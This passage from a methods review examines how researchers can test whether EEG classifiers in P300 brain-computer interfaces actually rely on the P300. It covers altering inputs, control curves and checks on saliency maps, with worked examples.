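The training data may have contributed too. Kirchner and Kim pooled everyone's epochs and trained a new classifier for each task, with 463 targets in the single task and 363 in the dual task. They also tested each classifier on the other task. The table shows the results for targets against standards, using the two parietal electrodes from 600 to 800 ms.

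| Classifier trained on | Accuracy in the single task | Accuracy in the dual task |
|---|---|---|
| Single task | 64% | 69% |
| Dual task | 74% | 72% |

The classifier trained on the single task did better when the parietal response was larger, but the one trained on the dual task did not. The dual-task classifier also scored 74% on the single-task recordings, so those recordings contained more class information than the original 64% suggested. Kirchner and Kim think the more varied responses in the dual task were better training data. Much of the apparent agreement between accuracy and the ERP therefore came from how well each classifier had learned. Researchers who want to know whether the output follows the P300 should train one classifier and keep it fixed across conditions.

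Even the two-electrode classifiers' accuracy did not always follow the ERP. The averaged responses to targets and deviants differed more in the dual task than in the single task, but accuracy at telling them apart fell from 70% to 67%.

The larger response also may not have been a larger P300. Kirchner and Kim suggest that the dual task added a "prospective positivity", a separate positive wave that occurs when a cue reminds someone to carry out a planned action. This wave would overlap with the P300 and continue after it. Participants also found the single task boring, so they may have paid more attention in the dual task.

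### Changes in timing that look like changes in amplitude

In their study of repeated and new faces, Li and colleagues kept the trials the same and changed the timing of the responses by computer. They trained EEGNet again to tell the two conditions apart after each of these steps:

| Recording given to EEGNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original epochs | 75% |
| Only the part not tied to the stimulus or the button press | 71% |
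| The same part, aligned in time within each condition | 77% |
| The same part, also aligned between the two conditions | 69% |

The brain responds sooner to a repeated face, and the fall from 77% to 69% suggests that EEGNet had used this difference in timing between the conditions. The timing difference had also distorted the averaged ERPs. Before alignment, the voltage difference between the conditions changed sign between about 400 and 600 ms, as if repetition first raised the voltage and then lowered it. This reversal disappeared after alignment. An experiment that delays the P300 can therefore seem to change its amplitude, and an output that appears to follow amplitude may be following latency. Researchers should include each person's changes in both latency and amplitude in the model.

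The harm from jitter in this study is compatible with Solon and colleagues' finding that the network's output did not shrink for slow responses. Jitter may obscure the subtler differences between responses to repeated and new faces without preventing a network from detecting a large P300. The studies also measured different things, because Solon and colleagues compared the outputs of a fixed network, while Li and colleagues retrained the network at every step. Li and colleagues' accuracies therefore show how much EEGNet could learn from each version of the data.

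### Choose a manipulation that changes little else

A good manipulation changes the P300 without changing the stimuli or the required movements. The display in *Is Neural Activity Detected by ERP-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Task Specific?* (Wenzel, Almeida and Blankertz, 2016) would suit this. Thirteen people watched squares of five colours flash one at a time, with a random colour as the target in each run. They counted the targets, memorised their positions, or did a sum in which targets were worth ten and other squares one. They answered only after the run, so no movement distinguished targets from non-targets. Classifiers trained on one task detected targets above chance in the other two, so they probably did not depend on counting alone.

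Wenzel and colleagues did not try to vary the size of the P300, but researchers could vary it with this display by changing the gap between targets. A minimum gap of a few seconds would limit overlap between responses. According to earlier work that Solon and colleagues cite, the P300 stops growing once the gap reaches about 6 to 8 seconds. If a classifier relies on the P300, its output should level off at the same point, whereas there is no obvious reason why a gradual loss of alertness would stop there.

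Removing the need to report a stimulus changes the P300 more. In *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, the P3b disappeared when people didn't have to report the stimuli, whether or not they saw them. But the N1, an early negative visual response, appeared only in the no-report condition, so a change in the classifier's output could come from either component.

| Manipulation | What else may change |
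|---|---|
| Similarity between targets and other stimuli | The image, its relevance, counting |
| Time between targets | Overlapping responses, readiness, missed targets |
| Mental workload | Early visual response, P300 latency, reaction time, arousal |
| A second movement task | Prospective positivity, movement, interest in the task |
| Reporting or not reporting | N1, decision and preparation to respond |
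| Fast and slow responses | Timing of the button press, attention |

Changing the time between targets seems the best choice, provided that people count silently and any stimulus can be a target. The N200 is still a problem, because it may change along with the P300. Using two manipulations can help if they affect the two components in different proportions. If the effects add up,

change in output = β_P × change in P300 + β_N × change in N200

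where β_P and β_N are the changes in log odds per microvolt. Suppose that shorter gaps reduce the P300 by 4 µV and the depth of the N200 by 2 µV, and that the output falls by 1.0. Suppose also that workload reduces the P300 by 2 µV without affecting the N200, and that the output falls by 0.4. Then β_P is 0.2 and β_N is 0.1, so the classifier responds to both components, and more strongly to the P300.

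If workload had also reduced the N200 by 1 µV and the output had fallen by 0.5, the two experiments would give the same equation. Either the P300 alone (β_P = 0.25) or the N200 alone (β_N = 0.5) could explain both results. Testing more people or running more trials would not show which explanation is right, because the two components would still change in the same proportion.

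## Alter the input and inspect the trained classifier

Researchers can separate the P300's effect on the classifier from the N200's more directly by altering only the P300 in the recorded epochs and rerunning the trained classifier on them.

### Change one part of the epoch

The simplest alteration is to blank a time window, for example by setting every voltage between 300 and 600 ms to zero. Researchers have to do this to both targets and non-targets, because otherwise the blank itself would distinguish the classes. They then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from blanking an equally long window elsewhere. If the epoch includes a long enough window before the stimulus, blanking it shows how much the gap alone reduces accuracy, because that window contains no response to the stimulus.

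A flat 300 ms stretch with a sudden jump at each end is unlike anything in the training epochs, and a convolutional network's filters may respond strongly to the jumps. A more natural replacement is the same window from a randomly chosen non-target epoch of the same person. The control uses the window from another epoch of the same class. This keeps the class information, so any loss of accuracy comes from the joins or from breaking the link between noise inside and outside the window.

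Blanking an electrode is less specific, because each component spreads across many electrodes and mixes with others there. Csaky et al. (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, removed the electrodes at the back of the head to see whether their decoder depended on visual responses. Accuracy fell, but the decoder did not depend entirely on those electrodes. They call this a weak test, because signals blur across the scalp and removing electrodes doesn't cleanly remove the visual signal. Restricting a classifier to a few parietal electrodes, as Kirchner and Kim did, has the same weakness.

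#### Subtract the P300 from targets

Subtraction removes an estimate of the P300 and leaves the background noise in place. The estimate should be the difference between a person's target and non-target responses, not the whole target response. In the letter task, subtracting the average difference of 7.1 µV from the targets makes the classes equal, but subtracting the whole 11.4 µV response would leave targets lower than non-targets.

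The P300 estimate should also come from different epochs than the ones the classifier labels. Otherwise the subtraction removes any chance difference between the classes too, which exaggerates the loss of accuracy. With 20 targets, 80 non-targets and 10 µV of noise, the estimate has an error of 2.5 µV at each moment. Fitting a smooth curve to it, or scaling the group's average P300 to fit the person, reduces this error.

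Subtracting the average P300 from each epoch leaves part of the P300 in the data if its latency varies between trials. If the P300 has a width (standard deviation) of 60 ms and its latency varies by 60 ms, the average accounts for only 71% of the summed squared voltage of the single-trial P300s. The voltage left after subtraction, which accounts for the other 29%, averages to zero across epochs, so it doesn't affect a linear classifier's average score, but a neural network may still detect it.

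As a control, researchers can subtract the same curve at another time or with another scalp pattern. Changes of equal size in microvolts may not be equally detectable, because noise differs between electrodes and over time. Researchers can match the two subtractions better by giving them the same value of pᵀΣ⁻¹p, where p lists the voltages subtracted and Σ is the noise covariance matrix from the formula for d′. Both changes are then equally detectable against that person's noise.

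If people pressed a button for targets, the subtraction also removes some movement-related activity and so tests reliance on both.

#### Add a P300 to non-targets, or move it

If a classifier relies on the P300, adding a P300 to non-target epochs should raise its output. For a linear classifier with weights w, adding a P300 with voltages p changes the score by wᵀp in every epoch, so doubling the P300 doubles the change. A network's response can level off or differ between epochs, so it helps to add the P300 at several amplitudes and plot the log odds against amplitude.

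A useful control is to add the same curve upside down. A network that reacts to any unfamiliar change might raise its output for both curves, whereas one that detects a positive wave should raise it only for the upright curve. However, the upright curve adds a large P300 without the N200 that normally precedes it, so a network that requires both components might barely respond, even though it relies on the P300 in real targets.

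Researchers can also subtract the P300 and add it back earlier or later. If the classifier uses a fixed template, the P300's contribution to the score should be proportional to the match ρ between the template and the shifted response. The contribution would fall less in a network that tolerates differences in timing. As a control, researchers can shift another component, such as the N200, by the same amount. An inaccurate estimate of the P300 leaves a remnant at the old time and adds an error at the new one.

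Rescaling multiplies the estimated P300 in each target epoch by a factor such as 0.5 or 1.5. Halving the P300 keeps the epochs closer to the training data than removing it does. The control for rescaling is to change another component by an equally detectable amount. All these alterations should come before filtering and normalisation, so that the altered recordings go through the same processing as the originals.

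### What a fixed network uses and what the data make necessary

Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Plug-and-Play P300-Based BCI With Zero-Training Application*, blanked electrodes in two ways and got different results. In their study, 34 people controlled a lamp by attending to one of four icons on a screen. Each icon in turn played a 400 ms animation of a tapping finger, and the system chose the one with the highest probability of being the target. A spatial filter combined the signals from 31 electrodes to bring out the difference between targets and non-targets, and a DeepConvNet then classified the result. Kim and Kim trained both on data from 37 people in an earlier study and didn't adjust them for new users. The system chose the right icon 85.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

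They then set one electrode at a time to zero and ran the same filter and network again. Accuracy fell significantly for three parietal electrodes (P3, P4 and P8) and two occipital electrodes at the back of the head (O1 and Oz). (The electrode P3 is unrelated to the component P3.) But when they retrained the filter and network, leaving out one electrode at a time, none of the 31 drops in accuracy was significant after correction for multiple tests.

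These results are compatible because the fixed network used those five electrodes, but a retrained one could use other electrodes, probably neighbouring ones, in place of any of them.

The same distinction applies to components. Suppose targets are 10 µV more positive than non-targets in the P300 window and 5 µV more negative in the N200 window, with 10 µV of unrelated noise in each. The table gives the AUC of the best linear classifier after subtracting either difference.

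| Recording | Same classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| P300 difference subtracted | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| N200 difference subtracted | 0.74 | 0.76 |

When the P300 is removed from the input, the original classifier still gives most weight to the P300 window, which now contains only noise. The retrained classifier ignores that window and makes better use of the N200.

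Blanking the P300 window also removes the noise in it, so the original classifier's AUC falls only to 0.64. But its threshold is much too high for the altered input, so it labels 77% of targets and 89% of non-targets "non-target". Its balanced accuracy is 56%, compared with 60% for a retrained classifier. Researchers who alter the input of a fixed classifier should therefore report the AUC as well as accuracy.

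Kim and Kim conclude that a small group of posterior electrodes is enough for high accuracy. That is plausible, but they removed electrodes only one at a time. To test the conclusion, they would have to train a network on the posterior group alone.

The five electrodes also don't isolate the P300. Kim and Kim say the P300 is strongest over the parietal and occipital scalp, but the occipital electrodes also lie over the visual cortex. If people looked at the icon they wanted, its animation appeared in the centre of their vision and the others appeared towards the edge, so the visual responses could differ too. Blanking time windows at those electrodes could separate an early visual response from a later P300, which blanking an electrode for the whole epoch can't do.

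### Maps of importance

Researchers can also leave the input unaltered, calculate how much each electrode and time point contributes to the classifier's output, and plot the results as a map. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (2023), Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found 33 EEG studies that explained a neural network with methods of this kind, most commonly gradient saliency.

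Gradient saliency is the derivative ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the classifier's score S changes with one input voltage x. In a linear classifier, this is the weight on that voltage. For example, if the score is 2x₁ + x₂, the saliencies are 2 and 1, whatever the voltages are.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the input voltages. It works backward from the output, layer by layer, splitting each unit's relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed. The total relevance stays the same at every layer. In the example, the score is 4, and LRP assigns 6 to the first voltage and −2 to the second. A simpler method, input × gradient, multiplies each voltage by its saliency and gives the same result here.

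LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's internals. It divides an epoch into segments, makes many copies with random segments blanked, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which segments were present, and uses each segment's coefficient as its importance score. Because it blanks segments, LIME shares the main danger of blanking, which is that the altered epochs may look like nothing in the training data.

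#### A large weight without any class signal

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains which methods let researchers interpret a classifier in terms of brain processes. It is best known for pointing out that a linear classifier can give a large weight to an electrode that carries no class signal.

In the earlier example of noise cancelling, two electrodes had differences of 5 and 0 µV, and their 10 µV of noise correlated at 0.8. The best weights are

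w = Σ⁻¹δ = (0.139, −0.111)

The second weight is 80% as large as the first, although the second electrode records no P300. The classifier depends on that electrode to cancel noise.

Conversely, an electrode with a substantial P300 can get zero weight. If the second electrode had a 4 µV difference, the best weights would be (0.05, 0), because that electrode adds no information beyond what the first provides.

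Researchers can find where the class signal is by multiplying the weights by the noise covariance matrix. This turns the weights (0.139, −0.111) back into differences of 5 and 0 µV, and (0.05, 0) into differences of 5 and 4 µV. The result, called an activation pattern, shows where the P300 appears in the recording, whereas the weights show which voltages affect the classifier's output.

Gradient saliency has the same ambiguity, since in a linear classifier the gradient for each input is that input's weight. If a neural network's saliency map highlights frontal electrodes, the network may be using eye movements to recognise targets, or it may be subtracting them from the parietal signal.

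### Check the maps against a known answer

In real EEG, nobody knows exactly where the useful signal is, so Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal simulated EEG data. In one test, they generated 40,000 epochs in four classes, each class with a single ERP component mixed with noise. The four components were a positive wave at 60 ms, a positive wave at 900 ms, and two negative waves at 500 ms from different areas of the brain. A convolutional network classified the epochs with 74% to over 99% accuracy, depending on the noise.

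They then made importance maps of the trained network with twelve methods and measured what share of the total importance fell where the component was. They repeated the procedure after shuffling the training labels and after randomising the network's weights. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change completely in both cases.

Saliency maps often highlighted the right parts of the epoch, but they changed little after either kind of randomisation. DeepLift performed best. It compares the network's activity with its activity for a reference input, here all zeros, and traces the difference in output back to the input. LRP and input × gradient were nearly as good. GradCAM, which uses the activity of the last convolutional layer, located the signal well on the scalp but poorly in time. The comparison did not include LIME.

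The simulation is easier than separating the P300 from the N200. Each epoch contained one component, so the test doesn't show whether a good method can separate two components that occur together. Also, the known answer was the location of the signal, and a network might not use the whole signal.

*What does my network learn?* (Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues, 2025) used real recordings to compare EEGNet with ResNet, a deeper network originally designed for photographs. The two were about equally accurate at telling which of three images a person had seen (52% and 53%), but saliency maps emphasised occipital electrodes for EEGNet and central ones for ResNet. The researchers conclude that the networks learned different things, which may be true, and equal accuracy clearly doesn't guarantee similar maps.

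They also trained the networks to distinguish EEG before a sound from EEG after it. The saliency maps for the silent period resembled those for the period after the sound. This could happen even if the method works, because saliency shows where changing the input would affect the output. If a network recognises silence by the absence of a response at 100 ms, the voltage at 100 ms matters for both classes.

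They measured interpretability by correlating each map with the size of the person's average EEG response. For EEGNet and the three images, the correlation was 0.72 for GradCAM from the first layer and 0.39 for saliency. But a method that ignored the network and copied the average response would score 1. The researchers acknowledge that a network may still have learned something relevant when the score is low. By the same reasoning, a high score could also occur with a network that didn't rely on the known response.

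Checking a map against the network's behaviour is more informative. *Cortical-SSM* (2025), a study of imagined movement, did this with deletion and insertion curves. Researchers delete the voltages a few per cent at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record the probability the network assigns to the correct class. They also start with all the voltages removed and insert them in the same order. If the map is right, the probability falls steeply during deletion and rises steeply during insertion. Deleting voltages in random order provides a control.

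*EEG-Xplain* (2026) applied a similar check to foundation models, large networks trained on many EEG recordings before researchers adapt them to a task. Using recordings of epileptic discharges, it correlated each segment's rank in the map with its rank by loss of confidence. All six mapping methods gave positive correlations for one model, but the correlations for another were low and not significant. LIME's correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Several of the models divided the epoch into only five segments, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be significant. These results are a reason to check a map for each network separately, but they don't show that any one method always fails.

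#### When a map resembles the P300

Many researchers treat a map as confirmed if it highlights the times and places where they expect the P300. Borra and Magosso (2021), in *Deep learning-based EEG analysis*, made saliency maps of EEGNet for 25 people who heard standard tones, target tones and distracting sounds. The maps highlighted frontal electrodes at 350 to 400 ms and parietal electrodes at 400 to 650 ms, as expected for the P3a and P3b. Borra and Magosso say this match validates the method. Participants counted silently, so button presses can't explain the match, but it is less convincing because saliency maps change little under randomisation.

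A map can also fit the expected component and another explanation equally well. Mortier, Turkeš and colleagues (2023) found in *Classification of Targets and Distractors in an Audiovisual Attention Task* that their classifier mainly used parietal and occipital electrodes between 200 and 300 ms, which they interpreted as the P3a. But the target digits were black and the distractors dark grey, and in half of the conditions a tone accompanied each target. The classifier could therefore have used visual or auditory responses to these differences. Training and testing it only on the conditions without tones would remove the auditory explanation.

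### Two claims from 2026

Oliva, Changoluisa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* that their network identifies the P300. They used recordings of eight people who watched six images flash in random order and attended to one. Their recurrent network processed each epoch one moment at a time, carrying information forward, and produced an output at each of 32 moments. A final layer combined these outputs using learned weights. Adding this layer raised balanced accuracy from 71% to 80%.

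For one person, the final weights were largest at 375 to 500 ms and 750 to 900 ms. The researchers take the earlier period as confirmation that the network detects the P300. They are less sure about the later period, which falls 350 to 500 ms after the next image because a new image appeared every 400 ms. They suggest that the network may use a P300 to that next image as a sign that the current one is not the target.

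This explanation is reasonable, but the weights apply to the network's outputs, not directly to the EEG. An output at 400 ms can depend on anything the network received earlier, including an N200 at 200 ms. The weights therefore show when useful information was available inside the network, which may be later than when it appeared in the EEG.

The electrode weights are weaker evidence that the network relies on the P300. For the same person, the network's input weights were largest at Fp1 and Fp2, on the forehead just above the eyes. For another person, they were largest at occipital electrodes and Pz. Oliva and colleagues cite research in which the P300 was strongest at frontal sites, but blinks are also strongest there, and they describe no preprocessing step for removing them. The weights could also mean that the network uses the forehead electrodes to cancel out blinks, based on the reasoning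 of Haufe and colleagues.

Their third analysis used input × gradient, which did well in the simulations. It again highlighted Fp1 and Fp2 for the first person, mostly within the first 625 ms. They did not blank any part of the input or repeat the maps with randomised weights. The evidence is compatible with reliance on the P300 but, for that person, equally compatible with reliance on signals from the eyes. Subtracting the parietal P300 and, separately, removing blinks would help to decide between these explanations.

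The other claim comes from *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an assistant that learns which spaceships a player of a mixed-reality game regards as targets. The assistant relies partly on a neural network that classifies the player's EEG each time their eyes settle on a ship. They trained this network separately for each player, on a task in which players silently counted targets. They name the posterior P300, at 300 to 600 ms, as the main component the network uses.

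The first piece of evidence is that the average response of 57 people was more positive for targets than for other items at parietal and occipital electrodes during this period. This shows only that the P300 carries class information.

They also tested the trained networks themselves by setting each electrode to zero and measuring the fall in AUC for 41 people. The four most important electrodes were POz and Cz, on the midline, and Fp2 and T3, above the right eye and over the left temple. The researchers acknowledge that Fp2 and T3 don't match a known target-detection component. Even the largest average fall was below 0.02, which they attribute to the way the network combines all the electrodes.

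The true falls in AUC may be even smaller, because the researchers counted every rise as zero. If blanking an electrode had no real effect, but the measured change varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.01, the electrode's average importance would still be 0.004. The researchers also blanked whole electrodes, so they can't tell when the useful signal occurred. An N200, a P300 or a later eye movement at the same electrode would all contribute to its importance.

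The network may well rely mainly on the P300. To show this, the researchers would need to remove the difference between classes at 300 to 600 ms across the scalp, without retraining the network, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing an equally detectable difference at another time.

### Combine removal with the correlation

The original correlation shows that people with a larger P300 are easier to classify. Removing the P300 from the input tests whether these people also lose the most accuracy.

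Suppose another component, B, is always the same size as the P300, and both have 10 µV of unrelated noise. The table gives the AUC of three classifiers before and after researchers subtract the P300 without retraining them.

| Size of the P300 and of B | Uses only the P300 | Uses both equally | Uses only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µV | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
| 10 µV | 0.76 → 0.50 | 0.84 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
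| 20 µV | 0.92 → 0.50 | 0.98 → 0.84 | 0.92 → 0.92 |

Before the subtraction, the AUC rises with P300 amplitude for all three classifiers, so the usual correlation can't distinguish them. After the subtraction, the AUC is at chance for the classifier that uses only the P300 and unchanged for the one that uses only B.

The raw loss in AUC can be misleading. The classifier that uses both loses 0.15 at 10 µV but slightly less at 20 µV, because an AUC near 1 can't rise much further when the signal gets stronger. When each AUC is converted to d′, with d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC), the losses are 0.35, 0.71 and 1.41, in proportion to the P300's amplitude.

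Researchers can carry out the test as follows:

1. Use half of each person's blocks to estimate the P300 and its amplitude.
2. Score the fixed classifier on the other half, before and after subtracting the P300, and convert both scores to d′.
3. Plot the loss against P300 amplitude, with one point per person.
4. Repeat the subtraction with an equally detectable control curve for each person.

Researchers should report the average loss as well as its correlation with P300 amplitude. Subtraction removes more from people with a larger P300, and if a linear classifier gives the P300 even a tiny positive weight, its average score for targets falls in exact proportion to the amount removed. The loss could then correlate almost perfectly with amplitude while being too small to matter.

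They can also calculate how much of the original relation depends on the P300. Since each person's d′ before removal equals the loss plus the d′ that remains, the slopes against amplitude add up in the same way:

slope before = slope of the loss + slope after

For the classifier that uses both components, d′ rises by 0.14 per microvolt of P300 before the P300 is removed from the input and by 0.07 afterwards. Half of the relation between accuracy and P300 amplitude therefore comes from the P300 itself and half from B. Removal would reduce the slope to zero for the classifier that uses only the P300 and leave it unchanged for the one that uses only B.

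The control curves are essential because they are also larger for people with a larger P300. If the loss of accuracy from the control rises just as steeply with P300 amplitude, the network may be reacting only to the size of the alteration.
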